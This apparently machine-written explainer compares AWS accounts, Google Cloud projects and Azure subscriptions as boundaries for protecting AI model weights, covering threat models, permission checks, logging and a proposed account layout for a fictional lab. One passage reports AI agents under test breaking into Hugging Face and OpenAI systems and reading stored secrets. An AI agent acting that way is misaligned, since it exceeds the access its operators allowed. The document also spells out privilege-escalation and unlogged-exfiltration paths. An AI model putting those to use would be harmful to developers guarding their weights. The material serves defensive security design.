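# Multi-account and multi-project cloud designs for isolating AI model weights

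## Model weights, cloud accounts and the attackers they must withstand

Public cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure rent out computers and storage, and each lets a customer divide what it rents into units with separate permissions. The unit is an account on AWS, a project on Google Cloud and a subscription on Azure. "Account" here means any of the three where their differences don't matter. Companies commonly use several accounts to keep, say, a payroll database away from a test server. A developer of large AI models can use them to keep the files that make up a trained model out of reach of most of its staff and software.

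A large language model has two parts, an architecture and a set of weights. The architecture determines which calculations the model performs on an input, and in what order. The weights are the numbers used in those calculations. Training adjusts them over weeks or months until the outputs are good. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a hardware failure doesn't wipe out the whole run and researchers can return to an earlier state. The model that customers use is one of these checkpoints, usually after some further training.

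### Why one stolen copy is enough

Producing a model's weights costs far more than using them. RAND (2024), the American research organization whose five security levels for weights run from SL1 (amateur attackers) to SL5 (top-priority operations by the most capable states), cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who wanted to reproduce those models would also have needed the training data and the algorithmic improvements behind them. According to RAND, someone who steals the weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Many more engineers know the architecture than ever handle the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights. The prices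 date from 2024 and newer models have long surpassed these two, but the argument holds as long as training a model costs far more than running it.

A theft of weights is also hard to undo. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may notice nothing, and nobody can recall a file from a stranger's disk. RAND found at least one case, arguably two, in which a model that was among the most capable of its time leaked irreversibly, and pointed to a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. (Some developers publish their weights on purpose. Guarding particular copies of those has no point, and account design matters only for weights that the developer means to keep.)

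A stolen copy also comes without most of its safeguards. A developer that keeps its weights private sells access through an API, an interface that takes customers' text and returns the model's output. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes separate AI classifiers that check this traffic and block a narrow class of harmful material. The classifiers run beside the model on infrastructure the developer controls, so someone who runs stolen weights elsewhere can leave them out. The copy keeps the refusals trained into the weights, but Anthropic considers it likely that fine-tuning could easily remove such safeguards.

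### The jobs that need the weights

Weights would be easy to protect if they could sit in a vault. In practice several kinds of work need them every day:

- Training writes checkpoints, and reads one back whenever a run restarts.
- Evaluation loads a checkpoint and sets it tasks, to measure what the model can do and how safely it behaves.
- Fine-tuning takes a checkpoint, trains it further on narrower data and saves the result, which is one more file to protect.
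- Interpretability work examines the weights and the intermediate calculations to find out how the model arrives at its outputs.
- Inference runs a finished model to answer requests, from customers or from the developer's own staff.

These jobs do not all need the same access. An evaluator mostly needs the model's answers, which an interface can supply without handing over the weights file. Interpretability research is harder to do this way because it studies the model's internals. Still, RAND judged that most uses do not require flexible read access to the full weights, and that developers could put copy-resistant interfaces in front of the weights. If that is right, much of researchers' access to raw checkpoints is convenient but not necessary.

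Training and inference also expose the weights in different ways. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CLOAKLM* that weights in training change constantly and stay on a few tightly managed clusters. In inference, a fixed checkpoint goes out to many machines, often rented ones, and stays in their memory for as long as the service runs. RAND's list of environments that need protection also includes copies that other organizations run on their own premises, which are easy to forget. RAND also warned that a single less secure copy is enough for a theft, even where security is otherwise comprehensive. Developers therefore have to inventory all copies of the weights before making any decisions about accounts.

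The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should be able to open the weight files. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the developer cuts that number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND suggested that narrower interfaces would make the trade-off between security and access much easier, because people who can use the model through such an interface have less need to open the files.

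### A fictional lab

To help judge these trade-offs, suppose a lab has 120 researchers in three teams of 40. Each team works on one model family (a line of related models) and keeps 10 checkpoints of it. Each checkpoint has one trillion weights at two bytes each, or 2 terabytes (TB). Each team then has 20 TB of checkpoints, and the lab has 30 checkpoints totaling 60 TB.

The 2 TB figure in the example leaves out the working state of the training algorithm. A checkpoint from the middle of a training run usually includes that state, which can make the file several times larger, but a thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need it. A 2 TB file fits easily on a 4 TB portable drive, but sending it out over a network creates a lot of traffic. RAND counted the size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender because it makes copying easier to monitor or prevent.

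By the stricter view among RAND's experts, even one team of 40 is probably too many people to give direct access to a set of checkpoints, and 120 is certainly too many.

### How a cloud decides who may read a file

Every attempt to do something in a cloud account, such as reading a file, starting a machine or deleting a user, is a request that the provider's access system checks before anything happens. The party making the request is called a principal. Google Cloud divides principals into human users and workloads, which are running programs. A program needs its own identity. On Google Cloud this is typically a service account, which Google Cloud's *IAM principals* defines as an account for a machine workload rather than a person. Programs on AWS use roles, and those on Azure use managed identities.

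A policy is a document that sets out permissions. An administrator attaches it either to a principal, to set what that principal may do, or to a resource such as a storage bucket, to set who may use it. Cloud providers use the word "role" differently. On Google Cloud, a role is a named bundle of permissions, and administrators can grant permissions only as whole roles. On AWS, a role is an identity that a person or program can take on for a session to act with its permissions, if the role's trust policy allows it.

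Suppose the fictional lab runs on AWS and keeps its checkpoints in a weights account, which exists only to store them and control access to them. A researcher opens a file of evaluation scores in her team's research account. AWS identifies her, collects the details of the request (the requester, action, file and network address) and looks for policies that apply. One of them allows her to read the team's results, so the file opens. She then tries to download a checkpoint from the weights account, and AWS refuses the request.

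The reason for the refusal is the main technical argument for separate accounts. AWS denies every request by default. Within a single account, one policy that allows the action is normally enough to permit it, unless another policy forbids it. AWS's *How IAM works* explains that a request to another account needs both a policy on the researcher's own identity and a policy in the other account to allow it (IAM, identity and access management, is the system that checks requests). If a careless administrator in the research account gives her permission to read every file everywhere, that mistake could expose checkpoints stored in the same account, but she still can't read those in the weights account, because no policy there allows her to.

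Google Cloud has no such double check by default. It combines the policy on a resource with the policies on every container above it, so a role that an administrator grants on a folder applies in every project in that folder. Separate projects therefore help only if the grants higher up don't give unwanted access.

Whether a refusal holds also depends on the lab's procedures for granting permissions. On Google Cloud, a user who is denied permission can use the error message to send an administrator a request for access, and the action works once the administrator grants a suitable role. An attacker using the researcher's session can send the same request.

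Anthropic lists network segmentation, encryption and role-based access as separate measures. Account separation limits which principals can obtain permission to use a resource. Network segmentation limits which machines can exchange traffic, whoever is operating them. Encryption makes a stored file unreadable to anyone without the key. None of these measures replaces the others. A storage service will usually decrypt a file for any caller with the right permissions, including a thief with a stolen session. The weights of a running model also sit unencrypted in the memory of the accelerator, the specialized chip that does the calculations, as Jain and colleagues note.

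### Where an attack starts

Anthropic considered six routes to its weights: compromised employee devices, supply-chain attacks (through software or suppliers the company relies on), physical attacks, compromised cloud services, privilege escalation, and removal of the data itself. For account design, sorting attacks by the identity the attacker starts with is more useful, because an account boundary checks identity.

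An outsider can take over a researcher's laptop or session through malware, a phishing page or theft of the device. After the researcher signs in, the browser or command-line tool keeps a credential, and anyone who holds it can act as the researcher until it expires. To the cloud provider, the attacker's requests look like ordinary requests from the researcher. The attacker can do everything the researcher could, but must find a mistake in the permissions or a second victim to get further.

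Unlike a person, a service such as an evaluation system, job scheduler or model-serving API runs day and night under a service account, usually with standing access (permissions that are always active), and cannot be asked for a security key. Attackers compromise these services through flaws in internet-facing software or through misconfigured cloud resources. A service that runs an AI agent, a model that chooses and carries out its own sequence of actions, belongs in the same group, but the agent may misuse its access without any attacker. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face and into OpenAI's own internal systems, where they read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It makes little difference to the account boundary whether an intruder or the agent itself misuses the service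 account, since the permissions are the same.

Malicious insiders can steal material using access they already have. In January 2026 a jury found the former Google engineer Linwei Ding guilty of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice's summary of the trial evidence, Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI material from Google's network between about May 2022 and April 2023, while still an employee, and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. A separate cloud account for model weights would not have protected those documents. A later RAND report notes that a developer can centralize weights on secured servers, but algorithmic insights are spread across code, documentation, messages and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen.

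Account separation is meant for cases where an attacker hijacks a researcher's access or compromises a service. It can shrink the blast radius, meaning everything the attacker can reach after the initial break-in, but it does not prevent the break-in itself. With effective separation, compromising a principal that doesn't need to read checkpoints gives the attacker no path to them.

Whether an account boundary stops an insider depends on the insider's access. Anthropic uses "basic" for the risk from people who have neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process weights, and "sophisticated" for the risk from people who have persistent access or can request it for a limited time. Despite their names, these categories are defined only by access, not skill, so the account layout largely decides how many employees fall into each. If all 120 researchers in the fictional lab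 can open the weights account or request temporary access to it, the lab has 120 potential sophisticated insiders. If only ten can, the other 110 are in the basic group, and the boundary stops a disloyal member of that group just as it stops an outsider on a stolen laptop. According to RAND, measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as them.

The remaining ten people can cross the boundary legitimately, so the lab needs another way to control their access. Anthropic requires employees who need access to weights to authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval. The permission then expires automatically. But Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the scope of the security standard that these measures serve. Administrators of the weights account are probably the hardest to control, since they can edit its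 policies to give themselves access.

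## What an AWS account, a Google Cloud project and an Azure subscription each separate

AWS accounts, Google Cloud projects and Azure subscriptions all hold files, machines, encryption keys and the permissions to use them. They differ in where user identities are stored and in whether permissions granted at a higher level of the organization can apply inside them. These differences determine how much a lab gains by keeping its checkpoints in a separate account, project or subscription.

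If model weights are stored in a separate AWS account, most single mistakes made outside that account won't let someone read a checkpoint, as long as the account's own policies don't already let outsiders in. In a Google Cloud project or an Azure subscription, one careless grant higher up in the company's hierarchy can be enough to give someone that access.

### Three definitions

AWS's *Dedicated accounts structure* defines an account as a boundary for security, access and billing, with no access between accounts by default. Each account holds its own roles and resources. Companies usually join their accounts into an organization, where one management account governs the others, and sort them into organizational units (groups of accounts that share policies). A unit can pass down service control policies, which limit what the principals in an account may do, and resource control policies,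 which limit what anyone may do to the account's resources. Both only set limits, so an administrator can't open the weights account to researchers by attaching one of these policies to the unit above it.

A Google Cloud project sits under the company's organization, either directly or inside folders. Google Cloud's *Using resource hierarchy for access control* describes it as a trust boundary within a company, though roles granted on the organization or a folder also apply to the projects beneath it. Administrators grant roles through allow policies, which list who holds which role on a resource. Service accounts belong to projects, but staff sign in with identities that don't belong to any project.

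An Azure subscription depends on a second container, the tenant, which is the company's directory in Microsoft's identity service, Entra. The subscription holds resources and role assignments, and the tenant holds the identities, according to *Add an existing Azure subscription to your tenant* (2026) on Entra Diff, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. Each subscription relies on exactly one tenant to authenticate users, but many subscriptions can rely on the same one. According to Microsoft's *What are Azure management groups?*, all subscriptions in a tenant also belong to a single tree of management groups and inherit any role that an administrator assigns above them in the tree. New subscriptions go directly under the root by default.

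### One request through three permission checks

Suppose an evaluation program in the fictional lab's research container asks to read a checkpoint in the weights container.

On AWS, the program runs under a role in the research account, and the file sits in a storage bucket in the weights account. AWS runs its double check as two separate evaluations, one per account, according to AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic*. AWS (2025) lists the policies that count in each:

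- **Research account:** Any service control policies must leave room for the action, and the role's own policy must allow it. The lab may also have set a permissions boundary, which limits what the role can ever do, or a session policy, which narrows one session. If so, these must allow the action too.
- **Weights account:** Any resource control policies must leave room for the action, and the bucket's policy must allow the program's role or its whole account. If the lab encrypted the checkpoint with a key it manages, the key's policy has to permit decryption as well.

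An explicit denial in any of these policies overrides every permission. In AWS's example, a developer named Carlos tries to save a file to a log bucket in another account. The request fails because the policy on his role denies him access to anything with "log" in its name. He then tries to save to the production bucket. His role's policy and the bucket's policy both allow this, so the request succeeds.

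The double check protects less if the research side grants broad permissions. A role that can read any bucket already has its half of the permission, so one bad line in the bucket policy is enough to expose a checkpoint.

On Google Cloud, the program runs as a service account in the research project. Google Cloud evaluates all the relevant policies at once, but describes the process in stages:

1. Principal access boundary policies, which administrators attach to sets of principals, determine whether the program is eligible to use the weights project at all. A principal with no such policy is eligible to use any resource.
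2. Deny policies on the weights project, the folders above it or the organization can forbid the program to read files.
3. An allow policy on the bucket, the project, a folder or the organization must give the program a role that includes reading files.

Unless the lab has set up a boundary policy for the first stage, nothing in the research project affects the outcome.

On Azure, the program first obtains a token from Entra that proves its identity and lists its groups, then sends the token with its request for the file. According to Microsoft's *What is Azure role-based access control (Azure RBAC)?*, Azure then collects the role assignments and deny assignments that apply to the resource, including inherited ones. If a deny assignment applies to the program, Azure blocks the request. Otherwise, Azure looks for a role that includes the requested action, subtracts any exclusions written into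 that role, and tests any conditions on the assignment. The program does not also need a permission granted in the research subscription.

Azure has separate roles for managing a storage account (its name for a unit of storage inside a subscription) and for reading the data in it, so someone can have the first without the second. But a storage account also has access keys, and anyone with a key can read the files regardless of their data roles. Learn in Practice, a set of Azure study notes, points out that anyone with the general Contributor role can view those keys. Unless the lab turns off key access, it has to assume that every Contributor can read checkpoints, including people who inherit that role from a management group.

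### The containers compared

| | AWS account | Google Cloud project | Azure subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | No access from other accounts by default; both sides must allow a request | Inherits roles from folders and the organization; the resource side decides by default | Inherits roles from management groups; the resource side decides |
| Billing | Separate costs, which an organization can combine into one bill | A separate billing account pays, often for many projects | Separate costs; the payer need not be in the same tenant |
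| Quotas | Mostly per account and region | Mostly per project | Mostly per subscription and region; directory limits cover the whole tenant |
| Encryption keys | Belong to the account; each key's policy must allow its use | Belong to the project and inherit roles from above | Key vaults sit in the subscription but depend on its tenant |
| Network defaults | A ready-made private network in each region, with no link to other accounts | Usually a ready-made private network, with no link to other projects | No private network until someone creates one |
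| Still shared | Management account, organization policies and usually the identity provider | Organization and folder policies, and the staff directory | Directory, its administrators and settings, and the root management group |

The separate private networks in the network row keep a research machine from connecting directly to a machine in the weights container. But checkpoints usually sit in the provider's storage service, which callers can normally reach over the internet, so by default only the permission check stops a caller on the wrong network from reading a file. Separate quotas matter more for reliability than for preventing theft, because they keep a runaway job in a research account from using up the machines allotted to the weights account.

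### Stronger boundaries around the basic container

AWS's resource control policies are the newest of its controls described here, and they apply only to supported services. According to Native, a security vendor, the policies have supported Amazon S3, the AWS storage service, since November 2024, and the documentation listed 44 service entries as of August 2026, up from five at launch. AWS (2026) added support for DynamoDB, its database service, in February.

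AWS (2025) gives the example of a rule that blocks every principal outside the organization from reaching its storage buckets, whatever the individual bucket policies permit. This rule would not keep the lab's own researchers away from the weights, because the research account belongs to the same organization. The lab would need a stricter policy on the weights account that denies reads to everyone except a few named roles. Because the lab controls such policies from the management account, an administrator of the weights account can't let in an excluded role by rewriting the bucket policy. This partly restricts people who can otherwise edit their own access.

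Resource control policies don't affect resources in the management account, according to AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)*, so the lab should never keep checkpoints there. According to Native, the policies also don't restrict service-linked roles, the identities that some AWS services use to act inside a customer's account.

Google Cloud's principal access boundaries add a limit on the account making a request, which its permission check otherwise lacks. The lab could limit the service accounts in a research project to resources in that project. If someone mistakenly granted one of them a role on the weights bucket, it still couldn't read the checkpoints. According to Google Cloud's *Principal access boundary policies*, a boundary can list projects, folders or organizations but not single buckets, so this works best when the weights have their own project.

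These boundaries are easy to get wrong for two reasons. First, they are additive, so if one boundary limits a service account to its research project and another makes it eligible for the whole organization, the account is eligible for the whole organization. Second, a boundary on a project's principals covers its service accounts and the identities of AI agents in it, but not the researchers. The lab has to write a separate boundary for staff and attach it to the domain or sign-in system that their identities come from.

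Each boundary policy also has an enforcement version, which determines which permissions it can block. Google Cloud's *Permissions that principal access boundary policies block* lists reading stored files under version 2 and decrypting with a managed key under version 3, the current default. Version 4 adds more services, such as the one that stores passwords and other secrets. A lab that wrote its boundaries under version 1 has to update them before they protect checkpoints.

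Google Cloud's VPC Service Controls put a perimeter around the Google services in chosen projects. An attacker who steals a service account's credentials and uses them from an unapproved network can't read files inside the perimeter, even though the account has permission to read them. The perimeter also blocks copies from a bucket inside it to one outside, so a compromised program can't send a checkpoint directly to the attacker's own Google bucket.

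The perimeter covers only Google's services, so a compromised machine inside it could read a 2 TB checkpoint and upload it to another company's server unless separate network rules block that traffic. Services within one perimeter can also communicate freely, so if the lab puts its research and weights projects in the same perimeter, the perimeter does not separate them. Google also does not design the perimeter to fully control access to metadata such as bucket names, so an outsider might still learn something about which models the lab stores.

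On Azure, a second tenant is a stronger boundary than a subscription. Microsoft recommends a single tenant where possible, but advises several when a customer has little tolerance for unauthorized access by tenant members, which seems clearly true for model weights. Microsoft's June 2026 advice, reproduced in Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra tenants for critical business systems guidance* (2026), describes a dedicated tenant with its own administrators, sign-in rules and audit logs. Users and administrators in other tenants can't list the resources in it, according to Microsoft's *Resource isolation with multiple tenants*.

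If the lab moves a weights subscription to a new tenant, the subscription's role assignments don't transfer. Microsoft warns that users with those roles lose access, key vaults stop working until someone repairs them, and the lab must re-enable or recreate the identities its programs use. This is a nuisance during a training run, but it also forces the lab to decide again who needs access.

If a new tenant and the old one copy their users from the same Active Directory, the older Microsoft directory that many companies run on their own servers, an incident there still affects both. The June guidance suggests separate user accounts and devices for people who need the strictest isolation. It also lists drawbacks, including duplicate licenses and a second set of security settings to monitor.

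Microsoft's management tools can also link tenants. Dadzie (2026), in *Microsoft Entra Tenant Governance*, describes a service that lets administrators in a central tenant manage other tenants without having user accounts there. Tenants that staff create through the service have this link from the start. Petri's *Microsoft Launches Entra Tenant Governance for Multi-Tenant Security and Oversight* reports that the service has officially launched after its preview. The link is probably an improvement for forgotten test tenants, but in a weights tenant it can reopen the path from the main directory that the lab was trying to close, depending on the roles it gives the central administrators.

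### Hard cases

Suppose the lab uses Google Cloud and keeps its research projects and its weights project in one folder. To make sharing results easier, someone grants all 120 researchers the Storage Object Viewer role on the folder. Every project in the folder inherits the role, so every researcher can now read all 30 checkpoints, even though nobody changed anything in the weights project itself.

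Its administrators can't undo this with a stricter allow policy, because allow policies only add permissions. They would need to use a deny policy or a boundary, or have the project moved to another folder. They may not see the problem, since viewing an inherited policy requires permission to view the policies of the folder it comes from. The same mistake is possible on Azure, where a role for reading stored data can be inherited from a management group. It has no direct equivalent in AWS's service and resource control policies, which never grant access.

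Suppose the lab uses AWS and hires an outside company to evaluate a model, and an administrator adds the company's account to the bucket policy. Both sides must still allow each request, but the company's administrators now choose which of their people and programs can read the bucket. An attacker who takes over the company's account can make the same choice. The lab keeps more control if the bucket policy names a single role and allows it to read only one checkpoint. If the lab's organization has a resource control policy against outsiders, that policy blocks both kinds of access until someone adds an exception.

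The same handover can happen inside the lab. If the bucket policy names the whole research account, an administrator there can give any researcher access to the weights without asking anyone in the weights account.

If a lab's research and weights subscriptions share an Azure tenant, a Global Administrator of that tenant can gain access to both, even if they have different owners and no roles in common. Global Administrators run the tenant's directory. They have no automatic access to files in either subscription, but Microsoft's *Elevate access to manage all Azure subscriptions and management groups* describes how they can get it. A Global Administrator switches on one setting and receives the right to assign roles in every subscription. The administrator can then assign themselves a role that reads stored data and open the checkpoints without approval from an owner of the weights subscription.

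Limiting the administrator's role to a few hours doesn't necessarily close this path. If the role expires while the setting is still on, the administrator keeps the power to assign roles until someone removes it. The two subscriptions separate ordinary researchers from the weights, but the lab needs a second tenant to keep out a Global Administrator or an attacker who has taken over that person's session.

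The AWS management account is a comparable weak point. AWS's *Design principles for your multi-account strategy* warns that administrator access there gives privileged status across the organization, and that service control policies don't apply to the account. AWS recommends keeping ordinary work out of it. For emergency users, AWS describes a common arrangement in which one trusted person has the password and another has the physical security key, so neither can sign in alone.

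## Landing zones arranged for training, storing and serving weights

To protect its checkpoints, a lab needs a weights account, a place to keep logs that the weights administrators can't erase, a place to run training jobs, and a system that sets all of this up. For these purposes, AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft each publish a landing zone, which is a prepared layout of accounts, policies, logging and identity where a company then places its own work.

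The providers wrote these layouts for companies in general. An AI lab can use their advice on logs and security monitoring almost unchanged, but their advice on workloads (the programs a company runs) fits less well. They mostly sort workloads by stage, from development through testing to production, and put the tightest controls on production. A checkpoint from an unfinished training run would therefore count as development and get looser controls, even though it may be the lab's most valuable file.

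### The published layouts

AWS (2025) describes its Security Reference Architecture as guidelines for using its security services across many accounts. Below the management account, AWS places three organizational units:

- Security contains a log archive account and a security tooling account.
- Infrastructure contains a network account and a shared services account.
- Workloads contains an application account, which stands for whatever the company actually runs.

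AWS's broader advice on using many accounts adds optional units, including a Deployments unit for accounts that build and release software, a Sandbox unit where individual developers experiment, and a Policy Staging unit for testing policy changes before they reach everyone. An Exceptions unit takes accounts with unusual security needs, such as one for a confidential new application, and is probably the closest fit for a weights account in AWS's guidance. AWS also advises companies to group accounts by function or shared controls rather than by reporting lines.

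Google Cloud's enterprise foundations blueprint sorts projects into six folders. The development, nonproduction and production folders hold workloads, and each has its own project for encryption keys and another for secrets such as passwords. The networking and common folders hold what all environments share, including the central logs. The bootstrap folder contains the pipeline that builds the rest of the organization, along with the service account it runs under. By default, the blueprint allows no traffic to or from the public internet.

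In Microsoft's *What is an Azure landing zone?*, central teams run a platform landing zone for shared services, and each workload gets its own application landing zones, one each for development, testing and production. The *Azure landing zone Documentation* lists four platform subscriptions, for management, identity, connectivity and security.

Microsoft employee jtracey93msft (2025) announced the security subscription in *A New Platform Management Group & Subscription for Security*. Before July 2025, the default layout sent all logs to one workspace in the management subscription and installed Sentinel, Microsoft's security monitoring service, there. Microsoft still considers that layout valid, so a lab with an older landing zone may have operations and security monitoring in one subscription. In December 2025, however, Microsoft advised customers not to combine platform duties this way.

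### Why logs and security tools have their own accounts

The log archive account collects copies of every account's audit, configuration and operational logs, according to AWS's *Foundational OUs*. AWS strongly recommends keeping nothing else there, so that very few people need access to it.

An attacker who gains administrator rights in the weights account can copy a checkpoint and then delete any logs stored in that account. AWS's *Security OU* guidance on the security tooling account describes an organization trail, which records activity from all accounts in a single log and writes it to a bucket in the log archive. Administrators of the weights account can view this trail but can't change it, so the central copy survives even if the attacker deletes the local logs.

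AWS's *Security OU* guidance also describes how a company can protect the logs in its log archive. The company can lock them against deletion and use a validation feature to check whether anyone altered or deleted a file after delivery. Encrypting the logs with a key the company manages adds the same second permission check as for checkpoints.

The security tooling account runs AWS's monitoring services for the whole organization and lets investigators see into the other accounts. It should be separate from workloads so that someone who breaks into a training machine can't switch off the system that would report the break-in, and because only security staff should have such a broad view.

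AWS also keeps security tools and logs in separate accounts. The security team manages the trail from the tooling account, but the log files go to the log archive account, and analysts query them from outside that account. An intruder in the tooling account might therefore stop future logging, but couldn't erase existing logs without also breaking into the log archive.

AWS's default settings leave a serious gap in the trail. CloudTrail, the service that produces it, does not log data events by default because, according to AWS, there are so many of them. Reading a file from a bucket is a data event, so with the defaults a thief could download all 30 of the lab's checkpoints without leaving a record in the trail.

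AWS recommends turning on data events for critical buckets, and the weights bucket is one. A program that reads a 2 TB checkpoint in 64 MB pieces makes about 31,000 requests, each logged as an event. Investigators can use these events to work out how much of a checkpoint left the account.

A lab that works in several regions (AWS's separate geographic areas) has to repeat this setup in each one. AWS recommends disabling regions where a company has no workloads, which keeps an intruder from starting machines in a region that nobody monitors.

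### What the providers advise for AI

AWS (2026) published its current AI security guide in February 2026 for people who add AI to their own organizations and applications. AWS divides generative AI into infrastructure, models and applications, and the guide focuses on the models layer, which gives customers access to models and tools.

Its main example uses Amazon Bedrock, a service through which customers call models that AWS hosts. AWS's *Integrating a traditional cloud workload with Amazon Bedrock* puts the customer's ordinary software in an Application account and everything to do with AI in a Generative AI account. AWS separates the two because they have different owners and purposes, and because the split restricts access to sensitive data and limits the damage from a break-in.

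The Generative AI account can host inference, fine-tuning, document search and autonomous agents. Combining them may be fine for a bank that adapts a model to its own documents, but at the lab it would put the jobs that write new checkpoints in the same account as agents that use outside tools. AWS recommends encrypting customized models with customer-managed keys and running customization jobs on a private network with no internet access. The lab should use the same kind of network for its own training jobs.

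In an earlier version of the guidance, AWS said more about splitting the Generative AI account. It suggested separate accounts by stage, model or group of users, and said they might be necessary for customized models. It considered a single account workable for companies that mainly use ready-made models.

AWS also said there that model evaluation should take place in a development environment. For a company that calls a hosted model, this puts only test questions and answers in that environment. A lab evaluating its own model usually loads the whole checkpoint, so following this advice would put its newest weights in what is often its least guarded environment.

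Google's counterpart is closer to the lab's situation because it covers training as well as use. It adds an interactive project for experiments to Google Cloud's foundations blueprint, along with projects for testing models and deploying them to production. Data scientists work in the interactive project through notebooks (web pages for running code) with file downloads turned off. They can bring in source data but can't take data out or give anyone else access to the resources they create there. To change what runs in the testing and production projects, they submit code that a data engineer has to approve.

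Those rules would also help protect weights, but none of the projects that Google adds is only for storing models. Data scientists train models in the interactive project, so they work in the same project that holds the checkpoints. Google Cloud's *Generative AI architecture and use cases* is further from the lab's needs because it describes applications built on Google's managed Agent Platform.

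Microsoft calls AI "just another workload" and rejects the idea of a special landing zone for it. Microsoft's *AI Ready* does recommend separate management groups for internet-facing and internal AI workloads, to keep outside users away from internal business data. In its security guidance, Microsoft warns that thieves may target AI models. For the storage that holds the models, it recommends private network connections, encryption, strict access policies and monitoring, but does not call for a separate subscription. For customers who run AI on their own virtual machines, Microsoft suggests considering both time-limited access to sensitive accounts and confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect models while they run.

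None of these guides contains an account layout for a developer protecting its own weights. The providers say little about restricting access to weight files by the people who build the model, presumably because most of their customers never have such files.

### An account tree for the lab

A lab can keep AWS's security and infrastructure accounts as they are. It should group its other accounts by whether their programs need to read checkpoints, rather than by the usual split between development and production. This follows AWS's advice to group accounts by shared controls, though AWS does not apply that advice to weights.

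In the tree below, accounts labeled "AWS" come directly from AWS's guidance, those labeled "adapted" put published ideas to a new use, and those labeled "inferred" are based only on the lab's own needs.

```
Organization root
├── Management account .............. AWS
├── Security
│   ├── Log archive ................. AWS
│   └── Security tooling ............ AWS
├── Infrastructure
│   ├── Network ..................... AWS
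│   └── Shared services ............. AWS
├── Deployments
│   ├── Model build pipelines ....... adapted from AWS
│   └── Research build pipelines .... adapted from AWS
├── Exceptions
│   ├── Weights ..................... inferred
│   └── Keys ........................ adapted from Google Cloud
├── Model workloads
│   ├── Training .................... inferred
│   ├── Evaluation .................. inferred
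│   └── Inference ................... adapted from AWS
└── Other workloads
    ├── Customer API ................ adapted from AWS
    └── Research .................... inferred
```

Separating the customer API and inference accounts follows AWS's split between application and AI. Internet-facing software runs in the API account and forwards queries to the model servers in the inference account. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that software can query the model, as any customer can, but can't open the checkpoint.

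The grouping also makes it easier to set limits, because a service control policy on the "Other workloads" unit can deny every principal there read access to the weights bucket. If someone later adds the research account to the bucket policy by mistake, researchers still can't read the checkpoints. The service control policy backs up the resource control policy on the weights account.

The keys account and the weights account have different administrators, so nobody acting alone can both open a file and decrypt it. The keys account sits outside the Security unit because Control Tower, AWS's tool for setting up landing zones, restricts the creation of further accounts there.

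The limits in this table are inferred, except for those on the log archive and the broad outline of the security tooling account, which come from AWS. The rule that someone other than the author must approve code comes from Google Cloud's blueprint.

| Account | Purpose | Who enters | What it may read | What it may never do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Stores the 30 checkpoints | Ten custodians, for a limited time and with approval | Its own files | Run jobs |
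| Keys | Holds the keys that decrypt checkpoints | Three administrators who are not custodians | No checkpoints | Store model files |
| Training | Runs large training and fine-tuning jobs | A few cluster engineers | Training data and the checkpoint a job starts from | Connect to the internet |
| Evaluation | Tests checkpoints and studies their internals | A few evaluation engineers | Checkpoints waiting for a test | Send weights back with the results |
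| Inference | Runs finished models | On-call engineers, in emergencies | Released checkpoints | Read unreleased checkpoints |
| Model build pipelines | Turn approved code into running jobs | Pipeline maintainers | Code and settings | Run code that only its author has approved |
| Log archive | Keeps copies of all logs | Almost nobody | Logs | Run workloads or change stored logs |
| Security tooling | Monitors every account | Security staff | Logs, settings and alerts | Read checkpoints |

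Researchers don't enter any of these accounts in their daily work. To fine-tune a model, a researcher writes the code in the research account and a colleague approves it. The model pipeline then starts a job in the training account. The job reads the old checkpoint, trains the model, and saves the new checkpoint to the weights account. The researcher can view charts of the training progress and query the new model through an internal interface. She can also run small experiments in the research account, using models whose loss would matter little to the lab.

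This setup is vulnerable because the researcher's code runs in an account where it can read a checkpoint. An attacker who takes over her laptop could add a few lines that copy weights into the progress data, and the reviewer might miss them. The lab therefore also needs to limit how much data can return to the research account.

The model pipeline needs at least as much protection as the training account because it can start jobs that open checkpoints, even though it has no permission to open them itself. For its Deployments unit, AWS recommends a separate pipeline account for each application's set of accounts. In the lab's version, an attacker who breaks into the research pipeline therefore doesn't gain control of training jobs.

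### Changes on Google Cloud and Azure

On Google Cloud, where projects inherit roles from above, the lab has to change the blueprint's grouping in several places:

- The weights project needs a folder of its own, with as few roles as possible granted above it.
- Google's blueprint puts each environment's key project in the same folder as its workloads. A broad role on that folder could cover both the checkpoints and their keys, so the lab's key project needs a different folder.
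- The central logs share the common folder with pipelines, secrets and billing data. The lab should move them to a separate folder for the same reason.
- There is no management account. The service account in the bootstrap folder can change whatever its pipeline builds, so that folder needs the strictest access of all.
- Deny policies, principal access boundaries and service perimeters do the work of AWS's service and resource control policies.

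The differences are larger on Azure:

- Microsoft's layout has no subscription just for logs. Security logs commonly sit beside Sentinel in the security subscription, so an intruder there may reach both. The lab should add a log subscription with different administrators.
- The customer API belongs under Microsoft's "Online" management group for internet-facing workloads. Training, evaluation and inference belong under "Corp", the group for internal ones.
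- If the lab moves the weights and keys subscriptions to a second tenant to keep out Global Administrators, training and inference programs need identities that this tenant accepts, and the lab has to collect logs from two directories.

### Sharing accelerators between accounts

Because accelerators are expensive, a lab wants to move them freely between jobs, and separate accounts make that harder. The landing-zone guides discuss quotas only in general terms, so most of the advice here is inference.

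AWS sets quotas per account. Suppose the lab has reserved 4,000 accelerators for its training account and 200 for evaluation. A training run ends early, and the evaluation engineers want 1,000 of the idle chips for a week. They could start their jobs immediately if both teams shared an account, but with separate accounts they need a higher quota and the right to use the training account's reservation. Whether accounts can share a reservation depends on the product and the contract, so the lab should settle this before signing.

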